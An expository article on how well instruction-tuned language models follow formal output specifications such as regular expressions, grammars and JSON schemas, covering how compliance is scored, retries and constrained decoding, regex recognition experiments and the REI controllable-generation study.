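# Whether instruction-tuned language models can follow formal output specifications, and how compliance is measured

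## What a formal output specification is and how compliance is scored

A formal output specification is a rule about text that a computer program can check with a yes or a no, such as "Answer with a capital letter followed by exactly four digits." "Answer politely" doesn't qualify, because sensible readers can disagree about what is polite and no program can resolve the disagreement. Programmers need formal specifications wherever other software reads a language model's output. For example, a billing system that accepts only an invoice number in a fixed format can't process a sentence that contains the number.

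The simplest way to get a language model to produce text in a required format is to state the rule in the prompt. Compliance is easier to measure than most things about language models because a program checks the outputs. Even so, the same hundred outputs can get quite different percentages depending on who scores them and how.

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a single character) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Without further training, it only continues text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with good answers, so that it does what a prompt asks. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, traces the practice to two early systems, FLAN and InstructGPT. FLAN had 137 billion parameters and was trained on more than 60 tasks described in plain language. It beat the larger GPT-3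 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds it had not been trained on. People also preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Instruction tuning has since become routine for mass-market models.

Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. To get invoice codes, for example, a user might write that 12 becomes INV-0012 and 305 becomes INV-0305, then ask for the code for 427. Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025) write in *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* that such examples help with both the task and the expected format, but make errors less frequent without eliminating them.

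### Patterns, grammars and schemas

A regular expression, or regex, is a compact pattern that describes a set of strings. Most characters in it stand for themselves, and JSON Schema's reference page *Regular Expressions* lists the few that have special meanings. For example, `[0-9]` matches any one digit, `{4}` means exactly four of whatever precedes it, and `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the string. So `^INV-[0-9]{4}$` describes the 10,000 strings that consist of INV, a hyphen and four digits, such as INV-0427. It does not match INV-427, which has only three digits.

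A context-free grammar describes a set of strings by rewriting rules. Here is a grammar with two of them:

- S → x
- S → [S]

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines a grammar as a set of symbols that still need rewriting, a set of symbols that appear in the finished text, a list of rules and a start symbol. The grammar's language is every string that the rules can derive from the start symbol. For example, suppose the start symbol is S, and the rules allow S to be replaced by either `[S]` or `x`. One derivation goes from `S` to `[S]`, then to `[[S]]`, then to `[[x]]`. The language contains every string with an x inside any number of matched pairs of brackets. No classical regex can describe this language, because a classical regex is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of internal states, which loses count once the brackets nest deeply enough. (Many programming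 libraries extend their "regular expressions" beyond the classical kind.) Program code and most data formats nest this way, and grammars are the usual tool for describing them.

A schema describes the fields of a data object, with their types, allowed values, patterns and lengths. The common kind applies to JSON, a text format in which programs exchange named fields:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
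   "invoice": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^INV-[0-9]{4}$"},
   "paid": {"type": "boolean"}},
 "required": ["invoice", "paid"]}
```

This schema accepts `{"invoice": "INV-0427", "paid": true}`. It rejects the object if the invoice is `"INV-427"` or if `paid` is `"yes"` instead of true or false. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for an internet standard, defines a schema as a list of rules that determine which JSON values belong to a set, and a validator as the process that applies them. Because a schema works on values rather than on characters, as a regex does, an extra line break between two fields makes no difference. But a stray word before the opening brace makes the text invalid JSON, so validation never begins.

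The checker is the program that decides whether an output meets the specification, whichever notation is used. An output it accepts is compliant, regardless of the quality of its content. A checker can also be ordinary code that tests more than the three notations can express. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of checks across fields, such as whether a stated count matches the number of items listed, which JSON Schema cannot express.

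### Valid strings and right answers

A model can be given three different tasks using the invoice pattern. The first is to recognise whether a given string, such as INV-427, matches the pattern. The second is to produce any string that matches. The third is to give the number of a particular invoice in that form, which requires a string that is both valid and correct for that invoice.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A model that always replied INV-0000 would produce valid strings without any knowledge of invoices. It might still be very bad at judging other strings, because recognition has to work for any string, while production needs only one valid string. Producing the right content also requires information that the pattern lacks. For invoice 427, the pattern permits both INV-4270 and INV-0427, and the model can learn to pad with a zero on the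 left only from convention or a few-shot example. The draft by Dusseault and colleagues requires validation rules to accept or reject based only on the schema and the input, so a validator that follows it cannot check whether the output names the invoice the customer asked about.

Scotti and colleagues split correctness of content into factuality, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with the model's context. Read literally, their definition of faithfulness would include obeying a format, since the instructions are part of the context. It is more useful to treat format compliance separately and reserve faithfulness for whether the content is what the task or source requires.

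### The success rate and what changes it

The success rate is the fraction of outputs that the checker accepts. If 90 of 100 outputs pass, the rate is 0.9. If the outputs are independent, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/m, where p is the success rate and m is the number of outputs. In this example it is 0.03, so another model that scores 0.87 may be no worse. The uncertainty is greater when test questions are related. Kutomanov cites work in which the correct standard error was up to three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

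A regex check can require all of the output to match or only part of it. In Python, `re.fullmatch` requires the entire string to fit the pattern, `re.match` looks only at the beginning, and `re.search` accepts a fit anywhere. Without the anchors `^` and `$` in the invoice pattern, a search accepts "Sure, the code is INV-0427!" and also INV-04275, which has a digit too many. JSON Schema's `pattern` keyword works like a search. A test file in the source code of the Go programming language records that the string xxaayy is valid under the schema pattern `a+`. Anchors remove most of the difference between a search and a full match. However, Python's `$` also matches just before a final line break, according to a copy of the manual in the source code of the Chromium browser, so INV-0427 followed by a line break passes an anchored search but fails a full match. An evaluation that says only "we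 checked the output with a regex" therefore omits details that can change its scores.

Another choice is how much extra text and formatting around an answer to ignore. Strict accuracy is the success rate on the raw output. Loose accuracy also counts responses that pass after the program removes some of this extra material. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the benchmark IFEval, uses three edits: deleting the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, dropping the first line, and dropping the last line. Applying every combination of these edits, including none, gives eight versions of each response, and the response passes if any version does. Dropping both the first and last lines also removes a code fence, the pair of lines of backticks that many models put around anything that looks like code. Zhou and colleagues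 acknowledge that a response that breaks a word limit can pass once a line is removed, so they treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, also reports both scores.

Suppose the pattern is `^INV-[0-9]{4}$`, the right invoice is number 427, and a model has given four outputs.

| Output | Passes strictly | Passes loosely | Right invoice |
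|---|---|---|---|
| INV-0427 | yes | yes | yes |
| INV-427 | no | no | yes |
| INV-0427 inside a code fence | no | yes | yes |
| INV-9999 | yes | yes | no |

Strict accuracy is 2/4 and loose accuracy is 3/4. A person judging only the content would also give 3/4, but would accept a different set of three outputs. Only one of the four outputs is both strictly valid and correct. This figure can't be calculated from the separate rates, because it depends on which outputs fail which test. Whether 2/4 or 3/4 is the fairer figure depends on the software that receives the outputs. If it strips code fences before reading, the third output causes no problem.

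### Several constraints and several tries

Real prompts often contain more than one instruction, so compliance can be averaged over instructions or over prompts. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) defines instruction-level accuracy as the share of individual instructions that the outputs satisfy, and prompt-level accuracy as the share of prompts for which the output satisfies every instruction. If two prompts have three instructions each and the outputs fail one of the six, instruction-level accuracy is 5/6 and prompt-level accuracy is 1/2. The gap can be large in practice. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), where AI agents fill in audit documents and a grader checks the content against a list of criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.84% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 69.17% of runs.

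If a model meets each of n constraints with probability p, and the constraints are independent, it meets all of them with probability

pⁿ.

If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, it will meet all of them 72.9% of the time when there are three and about 35% of the time when there are ten. *SWE-IF* (2025) uses this calculation to explain why most advanced models met all their instructions less than half the time on its coding tasks when given three or more.

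Independence is an assumption, however, and it can fail in either direction. A code fence may break every constraint at once. If all of a model's failures were of that sort, three constraints at 0.9 each would be met together 90% of the time, whereas if no two failures ever coincided the figure would be 70%. Constraints can also get in each other's way. Harada and colleagues tried the product formula on six models from 2024. When they measured each instruction's success rate with that instruction alone in the prompt, the prediction for ten instructions missed the true prompt-level accuracy by 0.34 on average. When they measured the rates with all ten instructions present, it missed by only 0.02. So most of the error came from p itself, which sinks as the prompt fills up. In their programming tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule,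 and 20% of the time alongside five others. (An average miss of 0.02 is a little less impressive than it sounds, since joint success at ten instructions was often low and left little room for error.)

Retries pull the other way. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all of them fail. A model with a strict success rate of 0.5 reaches 0.875 in three tries. Researchers call this quantity pass@k, and a report that gives it without giving k has told the reader very little. The stricter counterpart, the probability that all k tries succeed, is pᵏ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) discusses it under the name pass^k, and it is the more relevant of the two for a system that must work every time.

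A retry loop can select only for properties that its checker tests. If the four invoice outputs above are equally likely on each try, and the software retries until one passes the strict check, compliance approaches 100% as more tries are allowed. But the loop accepts INV-0427 and INV-9999 equally often, so half of the accepted answers name the wrong invoice, however many tries it allows.

The formula also applies only to a single task, so using an average rate across tasks gives wrong results. Claude Opus 5.5 averages 69%, from which the formula predicts that it would pass a typical audit task at least once in eight runs 99.99% of the time, and in all eight runs about 5% of the time. *FinancialAuditBench* reports measured rates of 87% and 44%. The predictions are off because the model nearly always passes some tasks and almost never passes others. In the extreme case, where the model always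 passes half of the tasks and never passes the other half, the average is 50% and both eight-run rates are also 50%.

Even for a single task, the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of the chance of at least one success in k tries when the success rate p is itself estimated from a few tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the standard correction, 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where N is the number of recorded tries, c is the number of successes, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. With two successes in four tries and k = 2, this gives 0.83, while the simple formula gives 0.75.

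Tries are often not independent either. A model given the same prompt and settings tends to repeat the same mistake. *UpSkill* (2026) roughly corrects for this by counting k tries as about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the successes of any two tries. At ρ = 0.5, eight tries count as fewer than two. In other set-ups, the retries depend on each other by design. For example, Verma appends the checker's error message to the prompt before asking again, so the second attempt answers a different prompt.

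Some evaluations retry malformed outputs for reasons unrelated to compliance, so their main results don't show how often models failed to comply. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models imitate random sampling, discards malformed outputs and retries up to five times. Every output in its main analysis is therefore valid. The compliance figures are in a separate appendix. On one group of tasks, the small model Llama-3.2-1B needed a retry on 68.6% of calls, while GPT-5.4 needed none.

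### Forcing a valid output

Constrained decoding produces valid text by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break the specification. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives to the next token x, and let v(x) be 1 if x can legally continue the text so far and 0 if it cannot. The decoder then draws from p′(x) = p(x)·v(x) / Σ p(y)·v(y), where the sum runs over all tokens y and rescales the probabilities of the legal tokens so that they add up to 1. In practice, as *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes, the software sets the raw score of each illegal token to minus infinity before it turns scores into probabilities. Suppose a model's most likely answer is INV-427, but the pattern requires one more digit. The mask prevents the model from stopping after the 7, so it might produce INV-4270, which is valid but names the wrong invoice. Such an output is no evidence that the model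 followed the instruction, because a model that had never seen the pattern, or one with random weights, would pass the check just as reliably with the same mask. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decode-Time Grammars*, describe the guarantee as covering "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers", and they add that it does not ensure that the text will end or make sense. Lee and colleagues excluded from their experiments the condition in which the decoder enforces a format that the prompt never mentions, because the output was incoherent.

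### Measuring the rest of the answer

A program can check the content of a short answer as easily as its form when only one value is correct. The content of a summary or a letter is harder to check, so researchers usually measure its overlap with a reference text or have another model rate it.

Overlap scores compare the output with a human-written reference text. BLEU, developed for machine translation in 2002, measures what share of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, developed for summarisation in 2004, in its basic form measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Both are quick to compute and repeatable, but they measure matching words rather than meaning. If the reference is "Invoice INV-0427 is overdue by ten days", a sentence naming the wrong invoice, "Invoice INV-9999 is overdue by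 ten days", contains six of the seven reference words (86%), counting the invoice code as one word. The correct paraphrase "Payment for INV-0427 is ten days late" scores lower because it contains only four (57%).

A model judge is a language model that reads the output and grades it, usually against written criteria. It can recognise a paraphrase, and it sometimes works better than a program even when there is an exact answer. When Lee and colleagues scored mathematics problems, their automatic comparison kept missing correct answers in unfamiliar markup, so they had a model decide whether two answers were equivalent. But a judge also makes mistakes, and these may not cancel out. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether outputs met all of their instructions, and compared its verdicts with those of a program. At five instructions the program accepted 57.4% of outputs and the judge 81.5%.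 At ten the program accepted 21.3% and the judge 65.7%, so the judge's scores showed less than half of the decline the experiment was meant to measure. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a newer model would presumably miss fewer violations, but for word counts and required keywords a few lines of code still take less computation and give the same verdict every time.

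## Deciding whether a string matches a regular expression

A model presumably has to understand a pattern to write text that fits it. The most direct test of that understanding is to ask the model whether a given string matches. Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues (2022) used this test in *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* to study how models learn to follow instructions in general. They treated each regex as an instruction and had a model decide whether one string at a time matched it. They used regexes because a program can check every answer.

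### The 2022 experiment

Finlayson and colleagues built their regexes from the letters a and b and three kinds of operation. Two expressions written side by side must match one after the other, `|` means "either of these", and `*` means any number of repetitions, including none. Each regex could use up to six operations. The researchers kept only one regex for each distinct set of matching strings, because random sampling would otherwise have repeated the same few simple sets in different spellings.

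One way to check whether two regexes match the same strings is to convert each into its minimal deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA is a machine that reads a string one character at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. The minimal DFA for a regex is the one with the fewest states that accepts exactly the strings the regex matches. Two regexes match the same strings if and only if their minimal DFAs are the same apart from the names of the states.

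The scores below are for ByT5-Large, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that reads text character by character, after it was trained to take a regex and a string and answer "True" or "False". The training set had 1,000 regexes with 20 strings each, none longer than 15 characters. The test set had 500 other regexes, with an average of about 200 strings each. Without the training, ByT5-Large did no better than guessing. Neither did the much larger GPT-3 when it was only prompted, even after the researchers reworded the regexes into something closer to English.

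After training, ByT5 judged 97.1% of strings correctly, averaged over the test regexes. But it judged at least 90% of the strings correctly for only 89.6% of the regexes, and every string correctly for 69.9%. Finlayson and colleagues preferred the share of regexes with at least 90% accuracy as their main measure, because a model that understood a regex should make almost no mistakes on it.

### What made a regex hard

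The table gives the share of regexes in each group on which the model reached 90%.

| Easier group | Share | Harder group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 91.9% | Not star-free | 71.9% |
| Few matching strings | 95.1% | Many matching strings | 57.5% |
| Few operations | 95.2% | Many operations | 80.3% |
| Every part seen in training | 95.9% | Some part unseen | 87.5% |

A set of strings is star-free if it can be described using only union, concatenation and "everything except", without the repetition operator `*`. The set for `a*` is star-free despite the star in its regex, because it is every string that doesn't contain a b. The set for `(aa)*` is not star-free, because recognizing it requires tracking whether the number of a's is odd or even. Earlier theory and experiments with small models had suggested that transformers, the architecture behind nearly all language models, struggle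 with this kind of counting. ByT5 also struggled with it, despite being far larger than the models in those experiments.

The biggest gap is between regexes that match few strings and regexes that match many. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a regex with many matches resembles an imprecise instruction, which people can carry out correctly in several ways. That may be right, but the properties overlap. Every set that requires odd-even counting is infinite, and the table doesn't separate the effect of counting from the effect of size. The researchers did separate the effect of unseen parts from that of the number of operations, and the disadvantage of unseen parts disappeared when they compared regexes with the same number of operations.

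For the same regex, accuracy was also lower on strings that took the minimal DFA through many different states, so that the right next step depended on more of what had come before.

The regex `b|(a|(a|b)b)*` shows these difficulties together. It matches the single letter b, or any sequence of the blocks a, ab and bb. An a can stand alone or take the next b with it, so after the first a in a matching string anything may follow. Trouble can arise only in the b's at the start, which have to pair off. Apart from the string b itself, then, the regex matches exactly the strings that begin with an even number of b's (zero included):

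- bbbba splits into bb, bb and a, so it matches.
- bbba splits into bb and then ba, which no sequence of blocks can produce, so it doesn't match.

Finlayson and colleagues picked out the hardest cases in their test set, which paired regexes that were not star-free and had more than 64 matches with strings that visit at least five states. For this regex, those are the strings that start with three or more b's and have an a somewhere later. The model only had to tell whether the opening run of b's was odd or even. It was right 34% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

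Finlayson and colleagues then built a dataset of such cases and retrained the model on it. The retrained model reached 90% accuracy on 65.6% of the new test regexes and 100% on 15.2%. On the original, mostly easier regexes, it reached 90% on only 11.0%. The easier regexes use the same symbols, so a model that had learned what `|` and `*` mean should have handled them. More likely, it had learned patterns that worked for one family of expressions. Finlayson and colleagues did not test larger models and warned that these might behave differently.

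### Newer models on one short pattern

Newer models behave differently, at least on an easy case. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, ran a small recognition test to check that their models could read strings of letters. The regex was `^ab(abc)+$`, where `+` means one or more repetitions. They generated 100 strings of up to 17 characters, starting each from a valid string and changing one character half of the time. Each prompt contained one string, and the model had to answer yes or no, with no training on the task.

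GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-5 all scored 100%. Two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation scored 67% and 82%. Models with downloadable weights scored from 56% to 100%, and neither size nor instruction tuning explained their scores well. Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B scored 100%, while its instruction-tuned version scored 56%, barely above guessing. These scores exclude replies that contained no answer. Llama 3.1 70B was right in 86% of its answers but gave none for 36% of the strings, so it would score about 55% if missing answers counted as failures.

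The perfect scores show very little about regexes in general. Only five strings of up to 17 characters match this pattern, from ababc to the version with five repetitions of abc, so the valid half of the test just repeats those five strings. The invalid strings all have a permissible length, because changing a character doesn't alter the length, and a model can identify them by finding a break in the repeated abc. The pattern is also star-free, so a model could score 100% here and still fail on the odd and even runs of b's that ByT5 failed on. Even on this pattern, a model with a true error rate of 3% would classify 100 independent strings without a mistake about 5% of the time.

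Recognition gets much harder when the rules are longer. *RELIC* (2025) tested models including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on whether strings matched context-free grammars given in the prompt. One of its grammars has more than a dozen rules over meaningless symbols such as t59 and t139. Performance was "quite poor across the board", even though the invalid strings were random, which made them easier to reject than near misses.

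### Translating and rewriting regexes

Translating a regex into English and back is a harder test of understanding. Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) gave models this test in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, using about 20,000 regexes they generated over the digits 0 and 1, at increasing levels of complexity. The model first described the regex in English without copying it. A fresh prompt then gave the same model only that description and asked for the regex. A program compared the minimal DFAs of the two regexes, so an answer that was written differently but matched the same strings counted as correct.

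On the simpler regexes, GPT-4o brought back an equivalent one 66% of the time. Phi-3-medium managed 45%, Llama-3-70B 33% and Llama-3.2-1B 3%, and accuracy fell as the regexes grew more complex. A round trip has two chances to go wrong, so 66% is what a model would score if it got each step right about 81% of the time. (Two mistakes can also cancel out and count as a success, but Karia and colleagues argue that this is rare.)

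Their examples include failures at both steps. One model described `1*0` as one or more 1s followed by a 0, though `*` also allows no 1s, and then accurately translated this wrong description into `(1*)10`. In another case, the description of `1*11*` was correct, but the resulting regex was `1*1*1*`, which no longer requires a 1. ChatGPT also said `100*` and `1(0*)` were equivalent after explaining its reasoning step by step, although only `1(0*)` matches the string `1`.

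Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Hahn and Han (2026), in *Query4Regex*, tested somewhat newer ones on a related task, which was to combine or change given regexes according to instructions. Each of the 1,000 items asked for between one and three operations, such as joining two regexes, repeating one, or finding a regex for the strings that two others have in common. The instructions came either in English or in a small formal language, in which `CONCAT(r1,r2) -> o1; STAR(o1) -> out` means "join r1 and r2, then repeat the result". A program checked whether the answer was a readable regex and, if so, whether its DFA was equivalent to the correct one. These are the results when the prompt included five worked examples:

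| Model | English: readable | English: correct | Formal: readable | Formal: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 44.6% | 21.2% | 44.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 46.0% | 23.1% | 44.4% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 43.5% | 19.4% | 43.4% | 21.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 33.9% | 17.4% | 46.1% | 29.2% |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 47.0% | 19.8% | 46.9% | 28.2% |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 45.3% | 16.4% | 45.3% | 28.3% |

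The formal instructions helped the last three models, which are trained to reason through a problem before answering, but made little difference to the others or slightly hurt them. More operations made the task harder for every model. With formal instructions, Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy fell from 35.3% on one operation to 12.9% on three. A typical mistake was to lose track of what an operation applied to. If r1 is a and r2 is b, joining them and repeating the result gives `(ab)*`, but a model that repeats only the second part writes `ab*`.

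It is odd that models ranging from 14 to 120 billion parameters all failed to write a readable regex more than half of the time, and at such similar rates. A shared cause seems likely. Classical regex notation has no symbol for "the strings these two have in common" or for "everything except", and a model that invents or borrows one may produce something the checking program can't read. Hahn and Han don't break down the unreadable answers, so it is hard to know how many reflect a poor grasp of regexes and how many reflect a mismatch of notation. Among readable answers, Phi-4-reasoning was correct 63% of the time. All six models are also much less capable than the best now available, and Hahn and Han compressed the models' weights to save memory, which can reduce accuracy.

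### From recognising to producing

Writing a string that matches a regex can be easy even when judging whether a given string matches is hard. A model can match `b|(a|(a|b)b)*` by writing just `a`, but ByT5 did worse than chance at judging hard strings for that regex. ByT5 also did worst on regexes with many matching strings, although these give a model more ways to produce a match. The chance scores differ too, since guessing gets about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right, while a random eight-character string is almost never a valid invoice code. A 60% success rate would therefore be only slightly above chance for judging matches but far above it for producing such codes.

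Recent work treats recognizing strings in a formal language and generating them as separate abilities. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) sets both a recognition task and a generation task for each formal language it covers. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) argues that the two are different operations that fail in different ways, even when a single language model performs both.

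In their main experiment, Gupta and colleagues showed models 30 strings that obeyed a hidden rule, which a three-state DFA could check, and asked them to complete another string so that it obeyed the rule too. GPT-4o, which was perfect on the short regex, succeeded 74.8% of the time and GPT-5 77.9%, against 53.3% for random completions. A simple program that looked up which letters had followed similar ones in the examples reached 91.7%. The models had to work out the rule before they could follow it, so these results aren't direct evidence of a gap and don't measure how well the models would have written under a rule stated in the prompt.

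A model can misunderstand a regex and still write valid output. The model that read `1*0` as requiring at least one 1 would write 10 or 110 when asked for a match, and both are valid. Its mistake would show up only if someone needed the string 0. A misreading can lead to invalid output only when it permits a string that the pattern forbids. For example, misreading `1*11*` as `1*1*1*` permits one extra string, the empty one, and the output is invalid only if the model writes that string.

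## Regular-expression-style instructions for a fine-tuned and a few-shot model

*Toward Unified Controllable Text Generation via Regular Expression Instruction* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can write text that follows instructions in a short code that borrows from regular expressions. The code, Regular Expression Instruction (REI), specifies which words a sentence must contain, their order, and the sentence's length in words. One model learned REI through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, and another learned it from eight examples in the prompt. Both models followed length rules in REI far more often than GPT-3.5 followed the same rules in plain English.

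### The markup

Suppose a user wants an eight-word sentence that contains "customer", "paid" and "invoice" in that order. In REI, the request looks like this:

```
<expression> <mask_0> customer(0) <mask_1> paid(1)
<mask_2> invoice(2) <mask_3> <length=8> </expression>
```

The outer tags mark where the expression begins and ends. Each mask stands for any text, including none, like `.*` in a regex. The required words appear between the masks, and the numbers in parentheses give their order. The length label sets the number of words. Without the numbers and the length label, the request is the regex `.*customer.*paid.*invoice.*`.

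REI can also express alternatives. Options tags surround the whole list and choice tags surround each item, so a choice between "late" and "on time" works like `(late|on time)` in a regex. The expression can go anywhere in a longer prompt. For example, Zheng and colleagues placed one between the first and last sentences of a very short story to get the model to write the middle sentence.

A program checks an output by converting the expression into a regex and counting the words separately. Read literally, the regex above is more lenient than the request because it can match parts of words. For example, it matches the eight-word sentence "The customer left three unpaid invoices with us", which contains "paid" only within "unpaid" and "invoice" only within "invoices".

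REI can't do most of what regexes can. It has no character classes such as `[0-9]` and no way to repeat a group, so the invoice pattern `^INV-[0-9]{4}$` would need a list of 10,000 options. The regex `(ab)*` has no equivalent because it matches infinitely many strings. REI also can't forbid a word. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't require a set of words without fixing their order. A user could list every order as an option, but five words have 120 orders.

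REI can describe only star-free languages, so these experiments never required the odd-even counting that ByT5 struggled with. The models did have to count words, but only up to a stated number.

### Labels that keep count

Zheng and colleagues had the models number their words as they wrote. A labelled answer to the request above might be:

```
The_1 customer(0)_2 finally_3 paid(1)_4 the_5
overdue_6 invoice(2)_7 yesterday_8
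```

A program then removes the labels, which leaves "The customer finally paid the overdue invoice yesterday".

The labels let a model count words by reading the last number and adding one, then finish when it reaches eight. Without them, it has to keep track of how many words it has written, even though it writes in tokens and some words take several. The numbers in parentheses mark its place among the required words in the same way, so after `paid(1)` the model can tell that `invoice(2)` comes next.

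The labels complicate the comparison with plain English. The plain prompts asked for a word count, for example "exactly 7 words without counting punctuation", but did not ask the model to number anything. REI therefore differs from them in both its notation and its visible count, and the experiments don't include a version with only one of these differences.

### The two models

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned FLAN-T5-xl, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, on three existing datasets that they converted to REI. In the first, the model writes the missing middle of a short story. In the second, it writes an everyday sentence that includes a few given words. In the third, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. The researchers added length labels to some examples in the first two datasets. They trained the model to imitate reference answers, whereas some later methods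 reward a model when a program accepts its output.

At test time, FLAN-T5 first used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best. If the result failed the check, the model drew random samples until one passed, up to 512.

The other model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 available only through OpenAI's servers. Its REI prompts contained eight solved examples with the same structure as the new request. GPT-3.5 could succeed by imitating them, so its scores don't show that it had learned the rules of REI in general. The plain-English prompts also came with eight examples. If an output failed, the software tried again, up to eight times.

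### Success rates after retries

| Task | Plain English, GPT-3.5 | REI, GPT-3.5 | REI, FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story middle, fixed length | 42.09% | 96.80% | 100% |
| Story middle, required word | 99.01% | 99.44% | 99.78% |
| Story middle, fixed length and required word | 28.00% | 94.02% | 99.69% |
| News headline, fixed length | 28.87% | 79.51% | 100% |
| Several words in order, fixed length | 35.95% | 67.43% | 99.90% |

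Zheng and colleagues call the first three tasks position constraints because the new text has to fit between two given sentences, but the checker doesn't test whether it fits the story. A mask alone accepts any text, so the success rate is always 100% without a required length or word, and the first row in effect measures word counting.

In the table, REI helped greatly with lengths but hardly at all with a single required word, which GPT-3.5 already included almost every time. REI also made little difference when GPT-3.5 translated from English to German with certain German terms required. The model used 99.03% of the terms with plain instructions and 99.52% with REI on one test set, and 98.07% and 99.45% on another. The word labels most likely explain the gains on length, since only the length tasks used them.

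The gaps are too large to be due to chance. Even in the last row, which has the fewest test items (993), REI's 67.43% has a standard error of only about 1.5 percentage points.

Fine-tuning also carried over to new combinations. FLAN-T5 was not trained on the second, third or fourth task in the table. Its training included story middles and required words, but only separately, and it included lengths, but never with headlines.

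### What the first try shows

These final rates include retries, for plain English as well as for REI. Zheng and colleagues also report how often the first try succeeded:

| Task | Plain English, GPT-3.5 | REI, GPT-3.5 | REI, FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story middle, fixed length | 17.8% | 46.5% | 99.9% |
| Story middle, required word | 98.0% | 98.9% | 63.7% |
| Story middle, fixed length and required word | 10.0% | 52.5% | 76.6% |
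| News headline, fixed length | 14.4% | 35.6% | 94.9% |
| Several words in order, fixed length | 17.9% | 60.4% | 96.9% |

On the length tasks, GPT-3.5 was 2.5 to 5 times as likely to succeed on the first try with REI as with plain English, but its success rates above 90% on story middles of a fixed length depended on retries. When a sentence had to contain several words in order but had no length rule, GPT-3.5 succeeded on the first try 86.1% of the time with REI and 67.1% with plain English. REI numbers the required words, which may have helped GPT-3.5 keep them in order.

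FLAN-T5's transfer to new combinations looks weaker here. When it had to write the middle of a story using one required word, it failed on more than a third of its first tries, while GPT-3.5 almost never failed. FLAN-T5 reached its final 99.78% success rate through repeated sampling, so a user who samples only once would get a much lower rate.

Retries helped far more on some tasks than on others. Among the four fixed-length tasks, GPT-3.5 with REI did best on the first try when it had to use several words in order, but this was its worst task after retries. Its success rate on this task rose only from 60.4% on the first try to 67.43% within eight tries. If the tries had been independent and equally hard, a 60.4% chance of success per try would have produced 84% success within two tries and 99.9% within eight, so some requests must have failed repeatedly. Under the same assumptions, applying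 the retry formula to the final 67.43% gives a success rate of only about 13% per try, far below the measured first-try rate.

Newer models still fail repeatedly on the same prompts. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, five tries at prompts with several constraints. The extra tries raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas it would have risen by 51 to 54 points if the tries had been independent.

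It is uncertain how many tries were allowed for each final rate in the REI experiments, because the reported average numbers of tries don't fit the stated limits. In the last task of the table, 64% of the plain-English requests never succeeded. With eight tries each, those requests alone would have brought the average to 5.1 tries per request, but the reported average is 4.07. A limit of five would fit the plain-English averages on all four length tasks. REI's average with GPT-3.5 on the last task, 2.23, is also too low for a limit of eight. FLAN-T5's average of 1.39 on the third task is too low for a limit of 512, unless a "try" was a whole batch of samples. The first-try rates don't depend on the limit, so they are the better basis for comparing the methods.

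### Overlap with the reference text

In the last task, GPT-3.5 had to write a text of a fixed length that used several given words in order. Its success rate rose from 35.95% with plain-English instructions to 67.43% with REI, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, fell from 40.48 to 19.53. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the high overlap of the plain-English outputs might be a sign of poor instruction following.

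Overlap can indeed be high when a length rule is broken. Suppose the reference is "The customer finally paid the overdue invoice yesterday" and the request is for eight words that include "customer", "paid" and "invoice":

| Output | Words | Valid | Share of its words found in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer finally paid the long overdue invoice yesterday | 9 | no | 8/9 |
| Our oldest customer never paid that first invoice | 8 | yes | 3/8 |

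One extra word breaks the rule but barely changes the overlap with the reference, while a valid sentence about something else scores badly. BLEU would widen the gap between the two scores, because the valid sentence shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

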